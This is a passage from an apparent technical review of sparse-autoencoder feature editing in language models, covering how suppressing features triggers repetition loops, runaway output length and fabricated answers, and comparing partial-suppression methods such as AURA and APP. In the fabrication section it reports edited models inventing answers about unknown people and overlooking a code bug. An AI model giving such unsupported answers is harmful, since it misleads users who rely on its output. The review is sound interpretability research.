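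Lu and colleagues set out to compare four edit strengths, but they report one result per feature without saying which strength produced it. The large effects make full zeroing a reasonable guess, but they could also come from partial suppression. The description of the edit also doesn't mention the error term. If the program left it out, the model ran on an SAE reconstruction built from about 20 features per token, and the resulting damage would have affected all three experiments.

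The lack of a random control matters most, because zeroing some other highly active feature might have lengthened the output just as much. A matched control like McKenzie and colleagues' would have shown whether the effect is specific to these three features or whether almost any disturbance of this model's thinking makes its output longer.

### How suppression could start a loop

A four-step mechanism could connect the removal of a feature to a loop:

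1. The later layers receive a residual stream unlike those they met in training.
2. The evidence for any specific next word becomes weaker.
3. Copying from earlier text, which needs little understanding of the subject, then has more influence on the choice of word.
4. Each repetition makes another one more likely.

The evidence that unfamiliar input causes the long outputs is mostly indirect. Li and Janson found spoofing in attention heads and feed-forward blocks, but zero is the normal value for most SAE features. Features chosen for their high total activation are an exception. On the competition problems, feature 4416 had an activation of about 75 and feature 8893 about 53, while the mean over the 20 most active features was 9. If 75 is an average over all tokens, as these figures suggest, the later layers have rarely run without feature 4416 active. If the long outputs disappeared under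 mean ablation, the unusual activation level would be the likely cause.

Size can't be the whole explanation, though. By the same figures, the other 18 features in the top 20 averaged about 3. Feature 28634 is one of those 18, so it was probably much weaker than the other two, yet suppressing it lengthened the output most.

Lu and colleagues did not report the model's next-token probabilities, so it is a conjecture that the model had weaker evidence for the next word in their experiment. If the conjecture is right, the probabilities should become more evenly spread just before a loop begins. Not every edit has this effect. Farrell and colleagues' negative clamp left the model just as confident in a wrong answer, and Cho and colleagues' ablations of single-word features usually lowered the words' logits too little to make copying noticeably more likely.

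There is better evidence that copying sustains loops. As described below, looping decreases after ablating induction heads, the attention heads that look up what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. But this was in models that were already looping, so it doesn't show that the heads gain influence after a feature is suppressed.

Self-reinforcement has the most support, although again from unedited models. Its effect on length is easy to underestimate. Let $q_k$ be the probability that a model leaves a loop after the $k$-th repetition. The probability that it is still looping after $n$ repetitions is

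$$P_n = \prod_{k=1}^{n}(1-q_k).$$

If $q_k$, the chance of leaving the loop at the $k$-th repetition, is always 0.1, the model leaves after ten repetitions on average and has about a 0.5 percent chance of reaching 50. If $q_k$ instead starts at one half and halves each time, the model has a 29 percent chance of never leaving. So an edit might produce very long outputs just by starting loops slightly more often, without changing how the model behaves once a loop begins.

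*Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) argues that different mechanisms can sustain repetition, so a single explanation may not cover every loop. It cites work by Hiraoka and Inui on "repetition neurons", whose activation increases with each cycle, as self-reinforcement would predict.

Researchers also disagree about where the tendency to repeat comes from. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts explanations based on the training data with explanations based on the trained network. In support of the first kind, Li and others trained GPT-2 on collections of text sorted by how repetitive they were, and found a strong correlation between repetition in the training text and in the output. To show that the relationship is causal, they randomly blocked attention to repeated words during training. They think repetition in the training data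 also explains self-reinforcement, but acknowledge that they did not measure the effects of architecture and model size. Both kinds of explanation can account for why a model is prone to loops. But because feature editing changes neither the training data nor the weights, these explanations cannot account for why a particular edit starts a loop.

### Features whose suppression reduces repetition

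If loops depend on features of their own, suppressing those features should stop the loops. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, looked for such features in answers where a model repeated itself endlessly. For each repeated token, they compared every feature's activation at the token's first and last occurrences, and kept the features whose activation had increased most. Because they compared each token with itself, the differences could not come from the choice of word. In Qwen3-8B, one of these features stayed near zero throughout a normal answer, but in a looping answer it rose sharply around the start of the loop and stayed high.

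This selection guarantees that the chosen features rise during loops, so editing them gives stronger evidence. Adding a feature's direction to the residual stream made normal answers repetitive, and subtracting it reduced looping in answers prone to repetition. This additive steering could have pushed the feature below zero, so the result doesn't show whether setting it to exactly zero would be enough to reduce looping.

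Deng and colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that the features active in harmful loops were also active in useful repetition, such as when a user asked the model to repeat a question or when it copied out the options of a multiple-choice problem. They therefore decided not to train the model to keep these features low. Instead, they used steering during reinforcement learning to make one answer in each group loop, so that the model would learn to avoid looping. In models of three sizes, loops on about 10,000 held-out prompts became rare much faster than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

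Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, use the term "repetition features" differently, for features that make text repetitive when amplified. They searched GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, in two layers of each that contributed strongly to predicting a repeated token. They amplified one feature at a time by adding 1.5 to 2 times its original activation, scored the resulting text by how much of it consisted of repeated words, and counted the feature if the score reached 0.4. They usually found around ten such features per layer for each set of questions.

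Most of these features respond to names, dates or mathematical notation, and nothing in their descriptions suggests repetition. Amplifying them may simply make a model repeat words related to their subject, as with Arad and colleagues' feature for "primary".

Amplifying all of them together did cause repetition. On questions that asked for a list of items, the repetition score at layer 24 of Llama rose from 0.28 to 0.62, while amplifying ten ordinary features left it at 0.29. Some of the difference is due to selection, since Yao and colleagues chose the features for this effect, but the control shows that amplifying just any ten features isn't enough.

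For the opposite test, they clamped the features to 0.01, which is nearly the same as zero ablation. The repetition score on list questions fell from 0.28 to 0.19 in Llama and from 0.37 to 0.19 at layer 9 of GPT-2 small, which had been repeating "The Godfather" instead of listing different items. Scores barely moved on ordinary questions, which had produced less repetition to begin with. At layer 24 of Gemma, suppressing only the most influential tenth of the features raised the score on list questions from 0.29 to 0.36, but suppressing half or all of them lowered it. The layer has around ten features, so a tenth is one feature. This is the only sign in the experiment that removing a single feature might increase repetition, and because it is one result in a large table, it may well be noise.

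Yao and colleagues used ordinary features as a control only for amplification. The improvement on list questions could therefore come partly from disturbing the model in general, since any change to a looping answer might end the loop.

### The rebound after ablating induction heads

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, allowed for that possibility by also ablating random heads. They ranked the 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B by how strongly each attended to matching earlier text. They measured this on sequences of 50 random tokens repeated four times, where the model can predict the next token only by finding the previous copy. They then took 100 texts in which the model had started to loop, ablated heads from the point where each loop began, and let the model continue.

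Ablating the top 3 percent of heads (31) cut repetition sharply, but ablating larger fractions brought it back. Ablating random heads also reduced repetition somewhat, as expected when every text in the sample was chosen because it loops.

Doan and colleagues conclude that only a small group of heads is responsible for repetition. That explains why ablating more heads might not reduce repetition further, but not why it would increase it again. A likelier explanation is that removing many heads damages the model more generally, leaving it able to write only loops. In a separate test, where the model had to classify short sequences, the researchers found broken outputs after removing induction heads from Llama. The rebound in repetition suggests that removing too much can cause looping. However, all 100 texts already looped before the edit, so repetition could only return towards its original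 level, and the experiment couldn't show an edit causing looping in a text that wasn't already looping.

In the experiment with neurons, the researchers identified repetition neurons by comparing average activity in the 30 tokens before a loop began with the 30 after it. Setting such neurons to zero in the last fifth of the layers reduced repetition by up to 40 percent. But zeroing 250 of them also lowered the model's recall by between 38 and 68 percentage points on tasks where it had to recognize a pattern from ten examples. Useful pattern recognition and loops evidently depend on many of the same mechanisms.

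Zeroing 250 neurons in the middle layers lowered scores on the same tasks by at most 7 points, and Doan and colleagues recommend this as a way to reduce repetition. In their translation test, quality scores changed by less than one point, which supports the claim that the method does little harm. The share of distinct word pairs fell very slightly, so the test provides no evidence that translations became less repetitive. Zeroing the late neurons lowered that share by as much as 0.07, so removing neurons associated with loops can make other text less varied.

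### Which edits have caused loops

An edit intended to reduce repetition can increase it instead. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics*, used adversarial images and prompts to make models loop, then compared ways of stopping them. One method, AUSteer, adjusts individual dimensions of a model's activations. Under one type of text attack on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that accepts images and text, AUSteer raised the share of looping outputs from 32 to 84 percent and the average length from about 1,400 tokens to 4,096, evidently the limit. In another model under the same attack, it cut the share of looping outputs from 100 to 8 percent. The published averages fit a small sample of 25 prompts per setting, but a rise from 8 looping outputs to 21 is unlikely to be due to chance.

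Their own method scales down selected coordinates of the residual stream at one early layer. This is partial suppression, though of raw coordinates rather than SAE features. It reduced loop rates by 57 percent on average, and accuracy on two ordinary tests stayed within about half a point of the unedited model's. In one setting the loop rate fell from 76 percent to zero, but the average output also shrank from about 3,100 tokens to fewer than five. An answer that short can hardly loop, so the loop rate alone would make the result look better than it is.

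The clearest evidence that editing SAE features can cause loops comes from amplifying them. Raising about ten of Yao and colleagues' features by up to twice their original activation was enough to cause loops, while ordinary features at the same setting had little effect. Templeton and colleagues and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that strong suppression can also cause loops, but they pushed the features far below zero.

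The evidence that suppressing features only to zero causes repetition or runaway length comes mainly from Lu and colleagues' three features, which the model uses heavily while thinking. Suppressing one of them, at a strength they do not specify, led to runaway length, and there were some signs of repetition for two of the three. In contrast, zeroing McKenzie and colleagues' 26 self-correction features together did not lower the quality of a much larger model's first attempts. The number of features set to zero is therefore a poor guide to the risk of looping. How constantly the model uses a feature may be a better guide. A fair test would be to zero features with equally high total activation but no apparent role in reasoning, then count repeated phrases and unfinished answers separately.

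## Fabrication after suppression

Fabrication here means fluent content that nothing in the prompt or the model's knowledge supports. If a user asks when the invented basketball player Wilson Brown was born, any date the model gives is a fabrication. Fabrication differs from garbling, where the text stops making sense, as in the tomato soup recipe that listed "Vc. 100+". It also differs from plain error, where the model has what it needs but still gets the answer wrong, such as when it makes an arithmetic mistake.

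Researchers often use broader terms than "fabrication". *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) defines hallucination as fluent text that is incorrect or unsupported, which includes plain errors. *Where Confabulation Lives* (Ardoin, Cai and Wunder) uses "confabulation" for invented facts about unknown entities, which is closer to the meaning here. An accuracy score can't separate fabrication from other failures, since an invented date, an arithmetic slip and a string of codes all count as wrong. Some of the hallucination detectors described in *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) ask the question several times, which is a rough test of whether an answer has support. A model that has learned a date should give the same one each time, while a model that is guessing will often give different ones.

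Removing a feature could cause fabrication in two ways. First, the feature may signal that the model lacks an answer, so the model answers anyway when the feature is removed. Claude 3 Sonnet similarly overlooked a bug when its code-error feature was clamped to −5×. Second, a computation-level feature may carry an intermediate result. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can first work out "Texas" and then "Austin". If "Texas" is missing, the later layers still receive the request for a capital and may produce a different one.

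Losing the signal of ignorance should mainly affect questions that the model used to decline, while losing an intermediate result should affect questions that it used to answer correctly.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues looked for signals of ignorance in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature they then calculated

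$$s^{\text{known}} = p^{\text{known}} - p^{\text{unknown}},$$

where the two terms on the right are the shares of known and unknown entities on which the feature fires, measured at the last token of the name. The score for unknown entities is the same difference with the sign reversed. To find general features, they took each feature's lowest score over the four types of entity and chose the feature for which this was highest.

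The best features were in the middle layers, from about layer 9 of the 2B model. One fires on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

The SAEs came from the base models, but the researchers tested the features on the chat versions, which are trained to decline questions they can't answer. They steered by adding a feature's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn, with a strength of about twice the norm of the residual stream. Adding the unknown-entity direction made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown.

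Both of these edits amplify a feature. To remove one, the researchers changed the model's weights. They took every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream and subtracted its component along the unknown-entity direction, a row vector $d$ of length one:

$$W^{\text{new}} = W - W d^{\top} d.$$

Refusals fell sharply after this edit, which prevents every layer from writing along $d$. It affects more of the model than zero ablation at a single layer, but it doesn't push the residual stream in the opposite direction.

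This is good evidence for the first mechanism. The model had previously got every fact about these entities wrong, so any fluent answer it now gives is almost certainly unsupported. However, the researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so the fall in refusals doesn't show how many of the new answers were fluent inventions. They ran random controls for the additive steering but not for the weight edit. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

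Ferrando and colleagues also traced how the unknown-entity feature affects recall. Certain attention heads normally carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt, and the feature reduces their attention to the name. Removing the feature might therefore make these heads carry information from a name that has no facts attached, which is one possible source of invented details.

### The "can't answer" circuit in Claude

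Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question. Features for known entities suppress this group, which lets the model answer. When the model doesn't recognise a name, the group stays active and the model declines.

The model didn't recognise the name Michael Batkin, and it normally declined to answer when the researchers asked which sport he plays. When they activated the "known answer" features, or inhibited the "unknown name" or "can't answer" features, it said fairly consistently that he plays chess. This answer is fabricated, and its consistency shows that repeating a question won't always expose a fabrication. But inhibition in this work generally means clamping features to a negative multiple of their natural activation, so the result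 is evidence about strong suppression, not zero ablation.

The same circuit can fail without any edit. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named one that he hadn't written. They think the model recognised his name and so didn't decline to answer, although it hadn't learned which papers he wrote. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) draws the same distinction between familiarity and factual reliability in a study of four Polish language models. So a known-entity feature is only a rough guide to whether the model can answer a particular question.

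The circuit also implies that some ablations should reduce fabrication by making the model less willing to answer. Removing the known-entity features would leave the "can't answer" group active, so the model should decline questions even about people it knows.

### Two hundred features in Qwen3.6-27B

Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, tested whether entity features could improve refusal calibration in Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model. A well-calibrated model answers when it has an answer and declines when it doesn't. The best entity feature, at layer 31, separated known from unknown entities with a score of 0.814, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier trained on the next layer's activity scored 0.887, and the 95 percent intervals overlap.

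Steering this one feature had no effect on refusal calibration. Steering almost the same kind of feature had made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly 100 percent of the time, so a feature can detect unknown names without controlling refusals. Redundancy is a plausible explanation, especially since the effect was weaker in Gemma 2 9B than in 2B.

Vicentino then ablated the top 200 features together. The effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations away from the results of ablating random sets of the same size, which could easily have passed for control over refusals. Vicentino then had Claude judge whether the answers were correct:

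| Answers about known entities | Unedited | 200 features ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8% | 0% |
| Incorrect | 62% | 77% |
| Remainder | 30% | 23% |

The last row is calculated by subtraction and probably consists mostly of refusals and other non-answers. If so, the 15-point rise in incorrect answers matches an 8-point fall in correct answers and a 7-point fall in non-answers, and the model answered more often but never correctly. Better calibration would have lowered the share of incorrect answers, so Vicentino concludes that the ablation induces hallucination and that the features are not a "calibration knob".

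That conclusion about calibration is convincing, but the evidence of fabrication is weaker. These are known entities, so a wrong answer may be an error caused by damaged recall. The 7 points that came from non-answers are the best candidates for fabrication. Garbled text could also explain some of the increase if the judge counted it as incorrect.

The unedited model's results are also strange, because a 27-billion-parameter model got only 8 percent of answers right about entities it supposedly knew. The questions may have been hard, the judge may have been strict, or the program may have cut answers short. The model card *Qwen3.6-27B Full-Stack TopK SAEs* (caiovicentino1, 2026) reports that this model's long answers to maths problems had previously run out of room before they reached the final number. Whatever the cause, most answers were already wrong before the ablation, which increased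 the problem by about a quarter.

The random control may also be too easy to beat. The model card lists an SAE at layer 31 with 65,536 features, 128 of them active on each token. Two hundred features are 0.3 percent of that total, matching Vicentino's figure, so the study probably used this SAE. If the random sets came from the whole dictionary, each would contain on average only $200 \times 128 / 65{,}536 \approx 0.4$ active features per token, and ablating them would change very little. Random features with matching frequency and strength, like those of McKenzie and colleagues, would be a fairer comparison. Vicentino's warning would still hold with a better control, because a significant effect can be harmful.

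### Long answers with wrong reasoning

Evidence for the second mechanism has to come from questions that a model can normally answer. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) suppressed 25 features linked to reasoning in Qwen3-4B while it worked through problems step by step, in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*. They had looked for features whose activation differed most between prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning and prompts asking for a direct answer.

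They subtracted a multiple of the features' combined contribution from the residual stream at layer 29, at every token of the prompt and the answer. They chose the multiple separately for each test on validation data, so the edit could range from partial suppression to pushing the contribution below zero. The tests were GSM8K (school maths problems), a BBH puzzle about the order of three objects, and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

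| Test | Direct answers | Step by step | Step by step, suppressed | Average step-by-step length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.5% | 61.1% | 12.1% | 421 before, 479 after |
| BBH | 83.2% | 98.8% | 62.8% | 458 before, 401 after |
| GPQA | 32.8% | 18.8% | 21.7% | 510 before, 476 after |

Answers stayed about as long as before, but accuracy fell on the first two tests. He and colleagues conclude that writing at length isn't enough for reliable reasoning. On both tests, the suppressed model also did worse than the unedited model did without any written steps, so the edit did more than cancel the benefit of reasoning step by step. One explanation is that the model lost intermediate results, wrote plausible replacements and then relied on them.

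A limit on answer length may explain part of the GSM8K drop. GPQA answers averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12, which suggests that the program stopped them at 512. Cutting off many answers would explain why the unsuppressed GPQA score was below the 25 percent expected from guessing, and why accuracy rose slightly when answers became shorter. If the same limit applied to GSM8K, the longer answers under suppression would have reached a final number less often.

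The BBH result is harder to explain this way, because those answers varied far more in length and suppression shortened them on average. The BBH drop is therefore better evidence that the reasoning itself got worse, though without a random-feature control it could reflect general damage to the model.

Neither accuracy nor length shows whether the model fabricated anything. An answer could be wrong because the model put two objects in the wrong order, which is an error, or because it cited a clue that isn't in the puzzle, which is a fabrication. A broken answer could also be long because it repeats itself. To tell these apart, someone would have to check each written step against the problem and the steps before it.

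### The suppression-only zone

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) examines what replaces a suppressed answer. An attribution graph maps how features influence one another and the output. Birardi and Paulo used these graphs to group Gemma 2 2B's features by concept, such as "Texas" or "Austin". They then tried to swap one set of concepts for another, so that a prompt about Dallas would produce the capital of a different state. They ran similar swaps on book authors, company founders and painters' first names.

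In many cases the original answer disappeared but the intended new one didn't appear. Birardi and Paulo call this the suppression-only zone, and report that the output was generic or incoherent instead.

| Subject | Original answer gone, chosen features | Original answer gone, random features | Suppression-only zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% | 63.3% |
| Books | 64.4% | 88.1% | 66.2% |
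| Products | 64.4% | 87.4% | 44.3% |
| Paintings | 37.8% | 74.4% | 36.3% |

The figures for books can't both be exact, because the zone should be a subset of the cases in which the original answer disappeared.

The replacement outputs were mixed. A swap from Kansas to New Hampshire produced readable but wrong text about Oklahoma City and Tulsa. A swap from Ohio to Oklahoma produced text that began with "AddTagHelper", a fragment of code. A swap from Windows to the headset maker Oculus produced a product description instead of a founder's name. Only the first looks much like fabrication, and the published rates don't distinguish it from the others.

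The edit makes the results harder to interpret. Birardi and Paulo multiplied the original concept's features by −2. They describe this as driving the features to near zero, but a negative factor pushes them below zero. They also amplified the new concept's features by a factor of 20, so the replacement text may come from the amplification. In the Ohio example it evidently did, since the swap succeeded when they reduced the factor to 5.

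Editing random features removed the original answer more often than editing the chosen ones did for every subject except state capitals. The random edits also combined suppression with amplification. Edits this strong evidently remove correct answers easily, so losing an answer doesn't show that the suppressed features encoded it.

The successful swaps are better evidence that the model uses intermediate results. With the best combination of features and strength, the researchers redirected 72.8 percent of the state pairs to the intended capital, compared with 0.7 percent for random features. Swapping only the intermediate concept, such as the state, succeeded in 28.5 percent of cases on average over the four subjects, compared with 4.8 percent for swapping only the entity named in the prompt. The model therefore seems to use something like "Texas" on the way to "Austin". To show what the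 model writes when the intermediate result is missing, an edit would have to remove "Texas" without adding another state.

### Features that predict wrong answers

Some features might promote fabrication, in which case suppressing them should reduce it. Chen and colleagues looked for such features in Gemma 2 9B by scoring each one's direct push towards a wrong token over the correct one:

$$C_i = f_i\, d_i^{\top}(u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{correct}}).$$

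Here each $u$ is the direction in the stream that raises the score of one token. They used the 100 highest-ranked features out of 131,072 to train a detector of false answers. They describe these features as responsible for the errors, but the ranking score covers only the direct path to the output, and a detector can work with features that accompany errors without causing them.

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) tests this kind of claim on multiple-choice questions, using zero replacement, mean replacement and steering at several strengths. When the researchers turned selected features up by one, two and then four standard deviations, the shift in the model's preference between answers grew at each step in 51.8 percent of 8,256 cases, compared with 46.6 percent for random active features. A feature that predicts errors may therefore affect them little more than any other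 active feature does, so there is no strong reason to expect suppressing it to make a model more truthful.

### Fabrication, error or collapse

The evidence that suppression causes fabrication is fairly strong for features that signal ignorance. Removing the unknown-entity direction from Gemma's weights made the model refuse less often when asked about entities it had no correct facts about, and inhibiting "can't answer" features in Claude made it invent a specific answer. In both models, the suppressed features helped cause refusals.

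The evidence for fabrication is weak when the model loses intermediate results. He et al. show that accuracy can fall sharply without answers getting shorter, but ordinary errors, general damage to the model or, on GSM8K, a length limit could also explain this. In Birardi and Paulo's suppression-only zone, the outputs include wrong answers, generic text and garbled text, and the edits are much stronger than ablation.

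There is even less reason to expect fabrication from ablating an arbitrary feature. When Farrell and colleagues and Tiwari and colleagues zeroed features, answers either stayed the same or changed to another valid option. A direct test would zero unknown-entity features and matched controls on questions the unedited model declines and questions it answers correctly. Raters would mark each answer as correct, declined, unsupported, a plain error or garbled. If the first mechanism is right, unsupported answers should increase mainly on the questions the unedited model declines.

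## Partial suppression: the argument and the evidence

Setting a feature to zero removes everything it does, including anything useful. The argument for partial suppression is that a feature's useful functions may need only part of its normal strength, while the unwanted behaviour needs more. If so, some intermediate setting would stop the unwanted behaviour and preserve the useful functions.

### A feature at 10, turned down to 3

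Suppose a feature has a natural activation of 10 on some token, and a program scales it by 0.3, so that later layers receive 3. The effect depends on how those layers use the feature.

| What reads the feature | Unedited (10) | Scaled by 0.5 (5) | Scaled by 0.3 (3) | Zeroed (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A behaviour proportional to it | 100% | 50% | 30% | 0% |
| A computation that needs at least 3 | works | works | works | fails |
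| A computation that needs more than 4 | works | works | fails | fails |

The proportional behaviour falls by 70 percent. The computation that needs a feature value of 3 is unaffected, and the one that needs more than 4 stops entirely, as it would if the feature were zeroed.

Partial suppression looks excellent here if the user wants to keep the second computation and remove the third. If the user wants the opposite, scaling by 0.3 is the worst choice in the table, because it destroys the useful computation and leaves the unwanted one running. If both effects are proportional, scaling reduces them equally and gains no precision.

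Even the favourable case is fragile, because a feature's activation varies from token to token. With a factor of 0.3, an activation of 14 is scaled to 4.2 and the unwanted computation comes back, while an activation of 9 is scaled to 2.7 and the useful one fails. This factor gives the desired result only for natural activations between 10 and about 13.3. Other factors move this range, but its top is always a third higher than its bottom. Capping the activation at 3.5 keeps the useful computation and stops the unwanted one at every natural activation above 3.5. If later layers do respond to thresholds, capping may therefore work better than scaling.

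Scaling a feature down also removes a margin of safety. If a computation needs an activation of at least 3, a feature at 10 could lose 7 units to some other disturbance and the computation would still work. At 3, any further loss would break it, so the model may pass an ordinary test but fail on unusual inputs.

### A real threshold, in a robot

One of the clearest measured thresholds comes from a model that controls a robot. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on models that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They scaled one feature at a time, leaving the error term in place, and checked whether the simulated robot completed its task.

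For the instruction "put the bowl on the stove", zeroing feature 21 in the model π0.5 reduced successes from 30 out of 30 to none, and reduced the height to which the robot lifted the bowl by 14 cm. With the feature at half its natural activation, the robot succeeded 29 times out of 30 and the height fell by only 0.5 cm, a change small enough to be noise. A proportional effect would have reduced the height by 7 cm, so half the activation was evidently enough for nearly everything the robot used the feature for.

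For other features in the same part of the model, success also changed abruptly over a narrow range of scaling factors. Zeroing these features made the robot fail almost every time, so Jin and colleagues could not compare their effects on different tasks. They instead scaled 30 of the features by a factor of 0.7, one at a time, and tested each on the task they had used to select it and on an unrelated task.

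| Task | Success, unedited | Success, feature scaled to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The task used to select the feature | 94.7% | 70.7% |
| A different task | 97.6% | 70.7% |

The milder edit made the comparison possible, but its effect was still not specific to one task. Success fell by 24 points on one task and 27 on the other. The researchers think many of these features serve movements common to all the tasks, such as reaching and grasping. If two tasks depend on a feature in the same way, no scaling factor can impair one without impairing the other.

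The two results also show that the percentage removed does not by itself predict the harm. Removing half of feature 21 did almost no harm, while removing 30 percent of these other features reduced successes by about a quarter on average. Robot results are also hard to apply to language models, because a robot's errors accumulate as it moves and a single dropped bowl counts as complete failure. A gradual change inside the robot's model could therefore look like a sudden change in its performance.

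### Five ways to suppress a concept

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive comparison of full and partial suppression in language models, in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. They wanted a model to stop recognising one category, such as sports news, while still recognising the others. They used four SAEs with Gemma 2 2B and one with an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and edited each model's own neurons for comparison.

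The models had to label examples from five datasets: parts of speech (POS), named entities (NER), news topics (AG News), emotions, and encyclopedia entries (DBpedia). The number of categories ranged from 4 to 14. For each category in turn, the researchers applied five methods of suppression:

| Method | Features edited | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| Full masking | Those most active on the category | Zero |
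| Range masking | The same | Zero if the activation is typical of the category, otherwise unchanged |
| Adaptive dampening | The same | Reduced most if the activation is close to the category's average |
| AURA | All that detect the category better than chance | Multiplied by one fixed factor for each feature |
| APP | All in the layer | Multiplied by a factor that depends on the activation |

"Typical" means within 2.5 standard deviations of the feature's mean on that category. All five methods leave out SAE features that fire on fewer than a tenth of the category's examples.

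AURA comes from Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, who designed it to reduce toxic text by turning down a model's neurons. It measures how well each neuron detects the concept by its AUROC, the probability that the neuron is more active on a random example of the concept than on a random example of anything else. The factor is

$$\alpha = 1 - 2(\text{AUROC} - 0.5)$$

for neurons with an AUROC above 0.5. A perfect detector gets a factor of 0, a neuron no better than chance keeps its full activation, and one with an AUROC of 0.8 keeps 40 percent. This avoids the need to search for a good factor by hand, and a developer can build the factors permanently into the model's weights.

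APP, short for Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities, is Fereidouni and colleagues' own method. It adjusts the factor for each activation by estimating how likely that activation is to have come from the target category. If $p(x \mid c_m)$ is the density of activation $x$ on examples of category $c_m$, and $c$ is the target among $k$ categories, the estimate is

$$\pi(x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)}{\sum_{m=1}^{k} p(x \mid c_m)}.$$

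This is Bayes' rule with every category equally likely beforehand. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the feature's mean and standard deviation on the target, the new activation is

$$x' = \begin{cases} (1-\pi(x))\,x & \text{if } |x-\mu| \le 2.5\,\sigma,\\ x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the target is sports, and the densities of an activation of 10 on sports, world, business and science news are in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1 : 1. Then $\pi$ is 0.6, and APP reduces the activation from 10 to 4. If the ratio for an activation of 4 is 1 : 3 : 3 : 3, $\pi$ is 0.1 and the activation falls only to 3.6. APP can therefore reduce the same feature by 60% on one article and by only 10% on another.

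APP covers the whole range between ablation and no edit. It sets an activation to zero if that activation occurs only on the target category. An activation that is equally common in all four news topics keeps 75 percent of its value, and with 14 categories it would keep 93 percent. APP leaves activations more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean unchanged because density estimates are unreliable that far out. Oddly, this means it doesn't suppress an exceptionally strong activation, which could be the clearest sign of the category.

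### Accuracy, confidence and perplexity

A good edit should make the model fail on the target category and nowhere else. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore subtract the average loss of accuracy on the other categories from the loss on the target:

$$\Delta_{\text{Acc}} = D_{\text{Acc}} - D'_{\text{Acc}}.$$

They calculate a second score, $\Delta_{\text{Conf}}$, in the same way from the probability that the model gives to its prediction. They also report how much the edit raises perplexity. These are the results for news topics in Gemma, with an SAE of about 65,000 features and 93 active at a time:

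| Method | Accuracy lost on target | Accuracy lost on others | Confidence lost on target | Confidence lost on others | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full masking | 67.4 | 7.1 | 43.4 | 42.8 | 4.76 |
| Range masking | 67.2 | 8.5 | 43.4 | 30.9 | 0.54 |
| Adaptive dampening | 66.9 | 7.7 | 43.3 | 21.7 | 0.36 |
| AURA | 59.3 | 1.5 | 41.1 | 4.4 | 0.59 |
| APP | 62.4 | 2.2 | 41.2 | −3.1 | 0.23 |

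The losses are in percentage points. On accuracy alone, full masking and APP score almost the same (0.602 and 0.601), but their effects on confidence differ. Three methods cut confidence on the target by just over 43 points, which was probably all the confidence the model had. Full masking cut confidence on the other topics by nearly as much. The model then gave the right topic almost no probability, although it must still have ranked it above the alternatives in most cases. With APP, confidence on the other topics rose slightly.

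In this case, APP removed almost as much accuracy and confidence on the target as full masking did, so its advantage does not come only from being a weaker edit. On some other tasks, the weaker edit could explain the advantage. On emotions, with the same SAE, APP reduced accuracy on the target by 27 points, compared with 41 for full masking. Accuracy on the other emotions fell by 4 points with APP and 30 with full masking.

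The pattern is similar across all five tasks. Each cell below shows the accuracy score and, in brackets, the rise in perplexity for the same SAE.

| Method | POS | AG News | Emotions | DBpedia | NER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full masking | 0 (1.71) | 0.602 (4.76) | 0.120 (5.46) | 0.275 (3.89) | 0.382 (3.05) |
| Range masking | 0.052 (0.74) | 0.587 (0.54) | 0.146 (0.41) | 0.252 (0.45) | 0.497 (0.43) |
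| Adaptive dampening | 0.095 (0.53) | 0.592 (0.36) | 0.182 (0.23) | 0.222 (0.28) | 0.494 (0.31) |
| AURA | 0.406 (0.36) | 0.577 (0.59) | 0.336 (0.29) | 0.357 (0.49) | 0.519 (0.36) |
| APP | 0.302 (0.34) | 0.601 (0.23) | 0.231 (0.08) | 0.399 (0.11) | 0.507 (0.16) |

Full masking scored zero on parts of speech because it lowered the model's accuracy by 68 points on the target and by the same amount on the other parts of speech. Anyone who measured only the target would have judged it the most successful of the five edits.

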